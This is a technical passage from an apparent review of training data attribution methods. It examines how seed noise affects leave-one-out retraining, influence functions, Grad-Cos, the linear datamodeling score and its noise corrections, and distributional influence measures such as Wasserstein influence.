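The noise may even have been low. Kwok and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained network makes training much more stable, so runs with and without an image may have ended with very similar losses. Under the ordinary two-sample test, a strong enough correlation between matched runs can by itself raise the average p-value to the transformer's 0.786, as calculated earlier. The high p-value could therefore reflect unusually similar matched runs rather than amplified noise. Comparing the means and standard deviations of the attributions for each model would show which explanation is right.

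The transformer has 597,514 trainable parameters, compared with 225,034 in the small convolutional network, but it also differs from the convolutional networks in its architecture, pretraining and use of LoRA. One could test the effect of size alone by training several sizes of the same architecture from scratch.

### Low-noise pairs

Nguyen and colleagues found some low-noise pairs (p-value of at most 0.05) in their histograms of individual p-values for convolutional networks, but such pairs were "practically non-existent" for the transformer. They call low-noise pairs rare but consistently present, and they advise researchers to trust attributions only for these pairs and to evaluate estimators on them.

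The share of pairs that passed depends on the experiment. At least half of the MNIST pairs passed when only the batches varied. For the transformer on MNIST, the average p-value of 0.786 means at most about 23 per cent could have passed, even if every other pair had a p-value of 1. The histogram shows the actual share was far lower.

Even a sound test passes some pairs by chance, so finding some low-noise pairs is not strong evidence of real effects. For the same reason, the near absence of such pairs for the transformer is another sign that the test overstated the noise in that experiment.

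Nguyen and colleagues found some low-noise pairs in most of their experiments, but these may not be the same pairs each time. An image may reliably affect the loss on the misread 6 in networks that share one set of initial weights but not in networks that start from another. An engineer would want to know whether a pair stays low-noise when the initial weights change too.

The advice makes sense for someone building a benchmark. If the leave-one-out attribution of a pair is mostly noise, an estimator can match it only by luck, and including the pair makes good and bad estimators look alike. Limiting the benchmark to pairs with clear effects avoids this, but the benchmark then measures only how the estimators perform on easy cases.

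The advice is less useful to an engineer who wants to explain one mistake. Checking whether a pair is low-noise requires retraining many times with and without the image. By then the engineer has measured the effect directly and no longer needs the estimator for that pair. The advice would save work only if some easily computed property of an image predicted a reliable effect.

Nguyen and colleagues overstate the problem when they add that attribution cannot be used if there are no low-noise pairs. With ten runs per side, the test misses most small effects, and an average over more runs may still rank images usefully. Removing several images together can also have a clear effect even when removing any one of them does not.

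### Finding mislabelled images

Detecting wrong labels is a common way to evaluate attribution methods, because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues chose a random tenth of the training images and gave each its highest-scoring wrong label. They drew 50 networks trained on the corrupted data and computed each image's self-influence, its attribution to its own loss. A mislabelled image should have a high self-influence, because a network will rarely predict the wrong label unless it has trained on that image. They ranked the images by self-influence and counted the wrong labels at the top of the list.

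When they ranked the images separately for each of the 50 networks, the share of wrong labels found varied widely. They compared this range with the result of ranking the images once by their average score over all 50 networks, and concluded that detecting wrong labels is less reliable with a score from one network.

The wide range is a warning for anyone who plans to clean a dataset with scores from a single training run. Part of the range may come from the small number of wrong labels, only 15 on MNIST, so finding one more raises the detection rate by nearly seven percentage points. Across 50 random orderings of the 150 images, the number of wrong labels in the top 30 would typically range from zero to six or seven.

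The experiment doesn't show how much averaging helps. Averaging over the 50 networks gives only one ranking, so its detection rate can't be compared directly with the range across individual networks. Measuring how much the rate still varies after averaging would require several separate groups of 50 networks, with an averaged ranking from each. It would also help to compare the averaged ranking with the typical single network, because averaging could make detection more consistent without finding more wrong labels.

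Self-influence is also easier to measure than most attributions, because training on an image usually changes the loss on that image far more than the loss on any other. So a method that reliably finds wrong labels may still fail to identify which training images led the network to misclassify a particular 6.

### Single removals in other models

The experiments of Nguyen and colleagues show that noise can hide the effect of removing one image from a small dataset, but not that it must. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) reports the correlation between two full sets of leave-one-out retraining results, obtained with different seeds. For Cox regression, a standard model of survival times, the correlation was 0.997 on one medical dataset and 0.955 on another. For a model that represents the members of a small social network as points in space,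 it was 0.419.

These differences fit the explanation based on the shape of the loss. The usual Cox regression has a convex loss, so every run should reach nearly the same solution and even tiny effects are repeatable. The social network model has many possible solutions, but its correlation of 0.419 is still much higher than the 0.050 that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found between leave-one-out scores on MNIST. However, the network has only 34 members, so removing one changes the data much more than removing one image in a thousand.

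Averaging over seeds can recover single-example effects in neural networks too. It did so in the concrete-strength experiment of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, even though the averages for different removed examples differed only by tiny amounts and the outputs of individual retrained networks were almost uncorrelated with the predicted outputs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines its target as the expected leave-one-out score over the randomness of training.

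The paired GPT-2 experiment in *LoRIF* gives similar evidence for a larger model. The measured effects of removing each of 50 passages individually, averaged over 50 seeds, had a rank correlation of up to 0.40 with estimated scores. Pure noise would show no correlation on average. If the effects consisted of signal plus independent noise, signal would have to make up at least about 16 per cent of their variance to produce this correlation. The share could be much higher, because errors in the estimated scores also lower the correlation. However, the experiment used only 1,024 training passages, and each would matter less in a larger dataset.

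### Removing groups from larger models

For larger models and datasets, researchers mostly remove groups of examples. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a procedure that removes random groups and retrains the model several times per group, with new initial weights and batch orders. Removing too few examples produces too little signal.

The experiments of Vary and colleagues let us estimate the shortfall. They trained on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds per half, and fine-tuned each of two language models on 400 random halves of the data with 20 seeds per half, for a total of 28,000 training runs. The choice of half accounts for a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the variance in a single run's output, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of seed variance to data variance given earlier.

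A rough calculation extends this to single examples. Suppose the effects of the $n$ training examples simply add up, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these effects. The expected output then varies between random halves with a variance of about $ns^2/4$. If $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation due to the seed, it follows that

$$\frac{s}{\sigma_\varepsilon}\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{\lambda n}}$$

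The last column below uses this formula. Those figures are estimates, not measurements by Vary and colleagues.

| Model and data | Training examples | $\lambda$ | Share of variance due to the data | Typical single effect relative to seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.43 | 23% | 0.005 |
| BERT, question answering | 50,000 | 0.19 | 84% | 0.021 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 4,656 | 0.39 | 72% | 0.047 |

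Removing half of either language model's training data has an effect that is clear in a single run, but the effect of removing a typical single example is far below the noise. By the power formula given earlier, detecting that effect would take about 7,000 runs with the example and as many without it for GPT-2, and about 670,000 of each for the CIFAR-10 network. Groups of examples whose effects are in the same direction are much easier to detect. If each example in such a group has an effect of typical size, removing about 30 from GPT-2's data would shift the output by as much as the noise in the difference between two runs. Matching the noise would take about 70 examples for BERT and about 290 for the CIFAR-10 network.

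These ratios also weaken the claim that larger models are noisier. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, hundreds of times as many as the small convolutional network of Nguyen and colleagues, yet the choice of data accounts for most of the variation in its output. Both language models started from pretrained weights, whereas the CIFAR-10 network started from random ones. Pretraining may matter more than size, although the tasks and measured outputs also differ.

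Some examples have effects well above the typical size. *LoRIF* reports an experiment with GPT-2 in which an attribution method ranks 232,585 training passages for each of ten test passages. Removing the 128 top-ranked passages, about 0.06 per cent of the data, and retraining with three seeds raised the perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, by 0.87 on average, so these passages had been helping. Removing the top quarter of the data raised it by 13.1. The effect per passage removed was about 30 times as large for the top 128 as for the top quarter, which suggests that much of the influence on a test passage comes from a small group of training passages.

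Removing the 128 lowest-ranked passages lowered the perplexity by 0.07, and removing the lowest quarter lowered it by 4.2. The number of passes through the data stayed the same, so the models trained on less data also received fewer updates. The difference is negligible for 128 passages, which make up 16 of about 29,000 batches per pass. Removing the lowest quarter also removed about a quarter of the updates, which makes the improvement more striking.

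As in the single-passage experiment, the confidence intervals leave out the variation between seeds, and three seeds are too few to estimate it well. The group experiment also has no control that removes 128 random passages. Retraining without random groups of that size, under the same seeds, would show how often a change of 0.87 occurs by chance.

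## Comparing estimators with retraining when both are random

Suppose an influence function ranks the 150 training images by their effect on the misread 6, and an engineer checks the ranking by retraining once without each image. If the two rankings look unrelated, the influence function may be wrong, or noise may be hiding the agreement. The retrained losses contain noise from the initial weights and batch order, which even a perfect estimator could not predict. The influence function's estimates are also noisy, because they use the gradients of one particular network.

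The effect of such noise on a correlation has a simple formula. Let $s_1$ be the share of the variance in the retraining scores that repeats from run to run, and $s_2$ the same share for the estimator. If the two kinds of noise are independent,

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{correlation without noise}\times\sqrt{s_1 s_2}$$

The correlation between two independent runs of the same method estimates its repeatable share. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's MNIST experiment, this was 0.050 for leave-one-out and 0.896 for Grad-Cos. So even if Grad-Cos measured exactly the right quantity, its scores from one network would have a correlation of only about 0.21 with leave-one-out scores from one run. (The formula holds only roughly for their rank correlations.)

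### Means, standard deviations and p-values

Random quantities have no single natural order, so Nguyen and colleagues compared summaries of them. For every train-test pair, they computed the mean, standard deviation and p-value of the attributions from leave-one-out retraining, influence functions, Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and the additional training step. For each summary, they then correlated each estimator's values with the leave-one-out values across pairs. Their main results are for the two-layer network on MNIST with new initial weights, and they report the same pattern in their other experiments.

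No estimator's mean correlated with the leave-one-out mean. The p-values correlated poorly too, so retraining and the estimators disagreed about which pairs were low-noise.

The standard deviations did correlate with those of leave-one-out, except for Grad-Cos. Nguyen and colleagues infer that some pairs are stable under both retraining and most estimators. But the test image alone could produce this correlation. They calculate the leave-one-out variance as the variance of the test loss with the training image plus the variance without it. Removing one of 150 training images hardly changes the variance of the test loss, so a test image whose loss varies widely between networks, such as an untidy 6, has a large standard deviation with every training image. The length of its loss gradient probably varies widely too, which increases the spread of influence functions, Grad-Dot and the additional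 step. Grad-Cos divides by that length, which would explain why its spread did not correlate. Correlating the standard deviations separately for each test image would show whether the training image contributes anything.

The estimators agreed much better with each other than with retraining. Influence functions and the additional step formed one group, and Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos formed another. The correlation between the groups was negative only because helpful examples get negative scores in the first group and positive scores in the second.

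Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. The additional step is nearly Grad-Dot with the sign reversed, so those two should agree even if they predict retraining poorly. Influence functions differ from Grad-Dot by the inverse Hessian, but in practice researchers add a constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal so that they can invert it. If the damping is large compared with the curvature, the inverse mostly rescales the gradients, and the influence function is nearly a multiple of Grad-Dot. Because this depends on the damping, the two need not agree, and Li and colleagues found almost no agreement between them in their logistic regression.

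### Local and global change

Nguyen and colleagues explain the results by the size of the change each method measures. An additional step makes a small, local change to a finished network. Leave-one-out retraining measures a global change, because it starts from the beginning without the example, which can alter everything that follows. Since the estimators correlate with the additional step, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the estimators also measure local change.

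Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already made this argument for influence functions. They split the difference between an influence function and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from random weights and continuing from the finished weights. A convex loss with a single minimum has no such gap.
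- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts like a penalty for moving away from the current weights.
- The non-convergence gap arises because most training stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Training further then changes the network even if nobody removes any data.
- Linearisation error comes from treating the network's response to removal as a straight line.
- Solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

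In tasks including regression, image classification and language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues call the first three parts "gaps" rather than "errors" because they come from asking a different question. They show that influence functions closely match the effect of removing the example while keeping the network's weights and predictions close to their present values. They call this effect the proximal Bregman response function.

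An engineer can use that answer to find images the current network depends on, including mislabelled ones, but may learn little from it about the next network trained from scratch.

The gap is real, but the lack of correlation between Nguyen and colleagues' means is weak evidence for it, because noise alone could explain it. They averaged each estimator over 50 networks, which should leave little noise in the estimator means. Noise is a bigger problem for the leave-one-out means because the effects are so small. In the Gaussian example, suppose we remove each of the 150 measurements in turn, averaging ten independent draws with it and ten without it. The true effects have a standard deviation of about $0.007\sigma$, while the measured means have errors of about $0.037\sigma$. Even a perfect estimator would then have a correlation of only 0.18 with the measured means.

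Noise is a less convincing explanation for the estimators' failure to match the leave-one-out effects in the MNIST experiment where only the batches varied, because those effects had an average p-value of 0.025. If the effects are real, the estimators must be measuring something else, but the flaws in the test leave that uncertain.

### Low-noise pairs only

Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only the pairs with a leave-one-out p-value of at most 0.05. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the estimators' means and the leave-one-out means rose but remained weak. The estimators still correlated strongly with each other. Nguyen and colleagues take the remaining weakness as a sign of the difference between local and global change.

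Removing noisy pairs raised the correlation, as it should if noise had been hiding part of the agreement. But selecting pairs by low p-value also raises the correlation by itself. If all pairs are equally noisy, those with the lowest p-values are those with the largest measured means, positive or negative. Restricting data to the extremes of one variable strengthens any correlation already present. For normally distributed values, a correlation of 0.10 over all pairs becomes about 0.23 among the 5 per cent with the most extreme means, even though the selection doesn't make the estimator any more accurate on those pairs.

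To avoid this, one could select the pairs with one set of seeds and measure the correlation with another. Any remaining rise would show that the selected pairs have larger true effects relative to their noise. Using separate seeds would also prevent chance errors in the selected means from counting against the estimators.

### Why Nguyen and colleagues call Grad-Cos overconfident

The table gives average p-values for leave-one-out and the estimators, all for the two-layer network.

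| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out | Additional step | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 150 images, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, 150 images, batch order | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.438 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images, initial weights | 0.761 | 0.362 | 0.464 | 0.475 | 0.247 |

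In the first row, Grad-Cos scores differ clearly from zero for nearly every pair, while many leave-one-out attributions do not. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident and warn against methods that are "unreasonably stable" when the ground truth is not. Even if Grad-Cos gives much the same answer on several networks, these results give no reason to expect retraining to confirm it.

Grad-Cos's stability probably comes from dividing by the gradient lengths. A network that fits the 6 well has a shorter gradient for it than one that fits it badly, so Grad-Dot can vary greatly between seeds even when the angle between the gradients stays the same. The angle between the gradients of two images of the same digit may be similar in almost every network, which would make their Grad-Cos p-value tiny even if removing one image did not noticeably change the loss on the other.

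"Overconfident" is therefore a fair description of the conclusion someone might draw from Grad-Cos, but the p-value does not show that the score itself is wrong. Grad-Cos is not measured in units of loss and gives no range for the effect of retraining. As the Gaussian example showed, an estimator can be much more stable than retraining and still be right. Influence functions also had lower average p-values than leave-one-out in 15 of the 18 experiments. The stronger evidence against Grad-Cos is that its means did not correlate with the leave-one-out means, but neither did those of the other estimators.

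### Noisy or broken?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply to this criticism under the heading "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". They judge an attribution method by whether it predicts the distribution of networks, because it cannot predict which network the next seed will produce. Removing one example barely changes that distribution, so with few runs even an accurate prediction of the change will look uncorrelated with the results.

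Their evidence is the concrete-strength experiment described earlier, in which the correlation between predictions and retraining rose from near zero for individual runs to about 0.9 for means over hundreds of seeds. They trained a network with three hidden layers for 580 steps and predicted the effect of each removal by unrolled differentiation, which follows the training run step by step and calculates how a small change in an example's weight would alter the final parameters. The predicted means were also closer to the retrained means than the original networks' mean was, so the method detected real shifts and not just a property that all the networks shared.

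This shows that a good estimator can have a low correlation with retraining when there are only a few runs. It doesn't show that every estimator is good, because unrolled differentiation accounts for the whole training run and so avoids most of the gaps that Bae and colleagues describe. In another experiment on the concrete data, influence functions had a correlation of about 0.9 with unrolled differentiation late in training, so they would probably predict the retrained means fairly well too. But if unrolled differentiation has a correlation of 0.9 with those means, the correlation between influence functions and the means is only guaranteed to be at least 0.62.

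More runs can distinguish between the two explanations. If noise is the only problem, the correlation between the estimator's mean and the leave-one-out mean should keep rising towards 1 as the number of seeds grows. If the estimator measures a different quantity, the correlation will level off below 1. Nguyen and colleagues' ten seeds are too few to show which happens on MNIST.

Another approach is to remove the noise by fixing the seed and every other random choice. Ilyas and Engstrom did this for the language model Gemma-2B, removing random sets of 1 per cent of its instruction-tuning data. The predictions from their exact influence calculation had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the losses after retraining, while the earlier methods they tested did no better than guessing. The measured losses had no noise that could explain this failure. But the earlier methods are designed to predict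 the average network, and a single network can respond to a removal differently from the average, so these methods may do better at predicting losses averaged over many seeds.

### Removing random halves

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the usual way to evaluate estimators by removing many examples at once. The paper's own estimator, also called TRAK, compares randomly compressed gradients, usually from several networks.

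To calculate the LDS for the misread 6, one draws perhaps 100 random subsets of the training data, often each containing half of it, and trains on each subset. For each subset, one adds up the estimator's scores for the images in it. The sum is a prediction of the network's output on the 6. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta(S_m))\big\}_{m=1}^{M},\;\big\{\textstyle\sum_{z_j\in S_m}\tau(z_j,z)\big\}_{m=1}^{M}\Big)$$

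Here $S_m$ is the $m$-th subset and $f$ is the output. If the output is the loss and helpful images have positive scores, the sum needs a minus sign, because subsets with many helpful images should give a low loss. The final LDS is an average over many test images. It depends only on the order of the subsets, so an estimator can predict changes a hundred times too large and still get a perfect LDS.

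The sum assumes that the effects of different images add up, which is only approximately true. Park and colleagues note that training on many random subsets and fitting the outputs with a regression can give nearly the best additive scores, but this may take tens of thousands of training runs. An estimator that comes close to those scores with a few trained networks therefore saves a lot of computation.

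Training on a given subset is still random, so many researchers train several networks per subset and average their outputs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 subsets and between 5 and 100 training runs for each, so evaluating the estimators takes up to 10,000 runs.

### How training noise lowers the score

Vary and colleagues analyse what happens when the number of runs per subset is small. In symbols, their noise model for a network trained on subset $S$ with seed $\xi$ is

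$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi)$$

where $F(S)$ is the average output over all seeds and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of $F$ between subsets, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the noise, and $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ their ratio. Averaging $R$ independent seeds leaves a noise variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. If the seeds are unrelated to those used by the estimator, the noise does not change the covariance between the predictions and the outputs. It does increase the variance of the outputs, and a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so

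$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without training noise. This is exact for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks. If predictions and outputs follow a joint bell curve, a Pearson correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to a Spearman correlation of $\tfrac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$. The two differ by at most about 0.02, so the same factor is a good guide to the LDS.

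For CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so using one seed per subset multiplies the correlation by $1/\sqrt{4.43}$, or about 0.48. The table gives this factor for all three of Vary and colleagues' experiments, calculated from their median ratios over test examples. QNLI is the question-answering task, and WikiText-2 is the Wikipedia text mentioned earlier.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
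|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, an estimator with a noise-free correlation of 0.50 would score about 0.24 with one seed, 0.38 with five and 0.46 with twenty. Scores from papers that use different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable. Comparing estimators on the same retrained networks is safer, because the noise multiplies all their correlations for any one test image by the same factor.

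Training on more subsets does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the lowered correlation more precise. Ordinary error bars do not reveal it either. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, measures how much the LDS varies with the seeds of the networks being attributed and, separately, across five sets of random subsets. The error bars are small in both cases, except for methods that score close to zero. But if every repetition uses the same number of training runs per subset, noise lowers all the scores by the same factor, so they can be close together and still be too low.

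The table also limits how much of a low score noise can explain. With scores averaged over ten networks, an influence function reached an LDS of 0.464 for GPT-2 using five seeds per subset. Dividing by 0.96 to correct for noise raises this only to about 0.48. The rest of the shortfall must come from the estimator or from non-additive effects of the training data.

### Correcting for the noise

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise variance from repeated runs and subtract it. For one test example, the procedure is as follows.

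1. Draw $M$ random subsets and train at least two networks on each, using different seeds.
2. For each subset, calculate the average output over its $R$ seeds and the variance of the output between those seeds.
3. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
4. Calculate the variance of the average outputs between subsets and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The remainder estimates $\sigma_F^2$.
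5. Divide the covariance between the average outputs and the estimator's predictions by $\sigma_F$ and by the standard deviation of the predictions.

The result is an estimate of $\rho$. Suppose we average the outputs of two seeds for each subset. The averages have a variance of 2.7 between subsets, and individual seeds within a subset have a variance of 3.4. Averaging two seeds halves the seed variance, so 1.7 of the 2.7 is noise and the remaining 1.0 is due to the data. If the ordinary correlation is 0.30, the corrected correlation is $0.30\times\sqrt{2.7/1.0}\approx 0.49$.

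With plain averaging, an engineer with a fixed number of runs has to choose between more seeds, which reduce the noise, and more subsets, which make the correlation more precise. Vary and colleagues prove that, with the best balance, the error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of runs. With the correction, it shrinks as the inverse square root, even with two seeds per subset. Judging by these rates, halving the error takes eight times as many runs with plain averaging and four times as many with the correction.

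On CIFAR-10, the estimate from plain averaging stayed too low even with 20 seeds per subset, while the corrected estimate from two seeds kept improving as subsets were added. Two seeds were also used to estimate the score that five would have given, for comparison with earlier papers. This estimate was as accurate as training all five seeds and took 2 to 5 times fewer runs.

The subtraction becomes unreliable when most of the variance is noise, because it leaves a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. The estimate of $\sigma_F^2$ can be negative, and the procedure then returns a correlation of zero. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues keep the corrected variance at or above a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation. Some of the bias therefore remains when $\lambda/R$ exceeds 3.

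Using few subsets also lowers the score. If the true Spearman correlation is 0.5, the average estimate from ten subsets is about 0.46. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a formula that also uses Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of subsets the predictions put in the right order. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the formula estimated the score as accurately as 96 without it. Four subsets were enough for a typical error of 3.2 per cent, but this took 160 training runs because they averaged 40 seeds per subset. They also averaged over 2,000 test images, so an engineer interested in a single image would need many more subsets.

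### Averaging several runs of the estimator

An estimator's predictions vary between networks in the same way. Vary and colleagues write each prediction as $G(S)$, its average over runs of the estimator, plus noise. If $c$ is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of $G$ between subsets, averaging the scores from $E$ independently trained networks gives approximately

$$\rho_{R,E} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Corr}(G,F)}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda/R)(1+c/E)}}$$

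For $c = 2$, the factor due to the estimator's noise is 0.58 with one network and 0.91 with ten. Vary and colleagues could usually use two networks to predict the score of an average over more networks to within 0.008. They needed five for the noisiest version of TRAK on CIFAR-10.

Averaging over more retraining seeds gives a better measurement of the estimator but doesn't change the scores it produces. Averaging the estimator over more networks improves the scores themselves, and the engineer can use the averaged scores. It would therefore be misleading to correct for the estimator's noise and present the result as the accuracy of scores from a single network.

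Averaging cannot raise the correlation above $\mathrm{Corr}(G,F)$, the limit set by what the estimator measures on average. Stable estimators such as Grad-Cos gain little from averaging because they have little noise to remove.

### Scores for more than the mean

The LDS compares average outputs, so an estimator can score well without predicting how removing training data changes their spread. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose a distributional LDS, which ranks subsets by the change in variance, or by the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of outputs before and after removal. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

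These rankings can differ greatly from the usual one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 20 subsets, each missing a random tenth of the data. For the concrete data, the two subsets that most changed the mean and the two that most changed the variance overlapped by 8 per cent on average, about what chance would give. For MNIST the overlap was 11 per cent. When the Wasserstein distance replaced the variance, the overlap was 47 per cent for the concrete data and 54 per cent for MNIST.

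The low overlap for variance may be partly noise. A variance estimated from 50 normally distributed outputs has a typical error of 20 per cent, and removing a tenth of the data may change the true variance by less than that. Comparing two variance rankings from separate sets of 50 seeds would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

### From halves to single examples

The ratios of 3.43, 0.19 and 0.39 apply only to random halves. Removing a single example changes the output far less, but the noise stays about the same, so by the earlier rough calculation the ratio of noise variance to signal variance becomes about $\lambda n/4$. The table shows how this affects an estimator's correlation with retraining. All its figures are estimates, not measurements by Vary and colleagues.

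| Model and data | $\lambda$, single removals | Perfect estimator, one seed | Seeds per removal for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 43,000 | 0.005 | 183,000 |
| BERT, QNLI | 2,400 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 450 | 0.05 | 1,900 |

So a perfect estimator would score 0.85 for GPT-2 on random halves with one seed, and 0.05 on single removals. The variance correction would not fix the comparison on single removals. If someone removed 400 passages from GPT-2's data, one at a time, and retrained with two seeds for each removal, the variance between the averages would be about 228 times the variance due to the data, which the correction is meant to recover. The sampling error in the variance between the averages would alone be about 16 times the variance due to the data.

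The ratios also depend on what varied between runs. For the pretrained GPT-2, the seed changed only the data order and the dropout, so the ratio could be much larger for a language model trained from scratch.

Although the ratio does not apply to single examples, the corrected correlation may. If effects add up exactly, the noise-free Pearson correlation over random halves equals the correlation between the estimator's scores and the true effects of the individual training examples. Retraining on random halves then measures how well an estimator predicts single removals on average, with much less compute than removing examples one at a time.

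If a training set contains two copies of an untidy 6, deleting one may change nothing. But about half of all random halves contain exactly one copy, and in those subsets that copy matters. An estimator that gives both copies a high score can therefore do well on random halves and still mislead an engineer who deletes one copy from the full training set. Ilyas and Engstrom found a related limit even with all randomness fixed. Their predictions were less accurate when they removed 20 per cent of the data instead of 1 per cent, because the response to removal was no longer linear.

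## Predicting the retrained distribution without retraining

Suppose an engineer has trained 50 networks on all the data and recorded each one's loss on the misread 6. To learn how one training image affected those losses, the engineer could train 50 more networks without it and compare the two sets of losses, but each additional image would require another 50 runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate the second set of losses from the first 50 runs, without retraining.

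### Influence as a difference between distributions

Let $\mu_{\mathcal D}$ be the distribution of final weights over training runs on the full data, and $\mu_{\mathcal D\setminus j}$ the distribution without $z_j$. Let $m$ be any number one can compute from a trained network, such as its loss on the 6. Write $X$ for the value of $m$ in a random network from the first distribution and $Y$ for its value in one from the second. The distributional influence of $z_j$ is then

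$$\text{DistInf}(z_j)=\Delta\big(\text{distribution of }X,\ \text{distribution of }Y\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever measure of difference suits the purpose. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest these:

- Mean influence is $\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$. If $m$ is the loss, this is the average leave-one-out attribution with its sign reversed.
- Variance influence is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$, which is positive if the networks disagree more without the example.
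- Wasserstein influence is the distance $W_2$ between the two distributions. For two equally large sets of outputs, one sorts each set, pairs the values in order, and takes the square root of the average squared gap.

If both distributions are bell curves, with means $\mu_X,\mu_Y$ and standard deviations $\sigma_X,\sigma_Y$, the distance has a simple form:

$$W_2=\sqrt{(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2+(\sigma_X-\sigma_Y)^2}$$

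The table applies the definitions to invented numbers. With all the data, the loss on the 6 has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Image removed | New mean | New standard deviation | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.14 |

A ranking by mean influence would put image B last, although removing it makes the outcome of the next training run much harder to predict. The Wasserstein distance reflects changes in both the mean and the spread, but it has no sign, so it does not show whether an image helped or harmed.

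These quantities depend only on the two separate distributions, so unlike the spread of a leave-one-out attribution, they are defined without choosing a coupling. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square attribution that any coupling can produce. It is zero for an image with no effect, whereas independent draws would give attributions that scatter widely around zero.

Measuring the shift by retraining is harder. Two sets of 50 outputs from the same bell curve typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations on this measure by chance. That is larger than the shift in the Gaussian example, so 50 independent runs from each distribution would not reveal it.

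The information-based score of Tailor and colleagues is related to variance influence, because the entropy of a Gaussian increases with its variance. However, their uncertainty comes from a Gaussian process used as a substitute for the network, not from differences between training runs. They designed the score to credit examples that make a prediction more certain, rather than examples with noisy labels.

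### Examples that change the spread

The small regression problem mentioned earlier has one input and one output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing $x_{30}$ shifted the average prediction at a chosen test input more than removing any other training point. Removing its neighbour $x_{31}$ had the largest effect as measured by Wasserstein distance, and mainly changed the spread of the predictions. This would happen if $x_{31}$ were the only point constraining the curve there, so that each network trained without it fills the gap differently.

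On MNIST, influence functions identified training images whose removal would change the variance of an output a great deal and its mean very little. These images differed from the ones with the largest effect on the mean, and retraining without them changed the distribution as predicted. An engineer could use this method to find data that make a model's behaviour unpredictable from one training run to the next, which an average score would not show.

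Influence functions did worse at ranking random subsets of the training data by their effect on variance. In those tests, on MNIST and the concrete-strength data, only differentiation through the whole training run captured the changes. Noise in the measured variances can't fully explain the failure, since one method succeeded. Identifying the most extreme images is probably easier than ranking many subsets with similar effects.

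Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked the training examples of an image-generating diffusion model trained on artworks. Mean influence, Wasserstein influence and the score from a single network each gave different top examples. This is weaker evidence than the MNIST result because the distributional scores came from only five networks, so some disagreement with a single network would arise by chance.

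### Following one example through training

To predict the second set of outputs, one has to know how each trained network would have changed if $z_j$ had counted for less. Suppose $z_j$ has weight $1-n\epsilon$ whenever it appears in a batch. Then $\epsilon=0$ is ordinary training, and $\epsilon=1/n$ removes the example. The final weights depend on $\epsilon$, and their derivative at $\epsilon=0$ is the response, written $v$ here. Unrolled differentiation computes it alongside training:

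$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch }t}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

$$v_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,v_t+\eta_t\,\frac{n}{B}\,b_t\,\nabla\ell_j(\theta_t)$$

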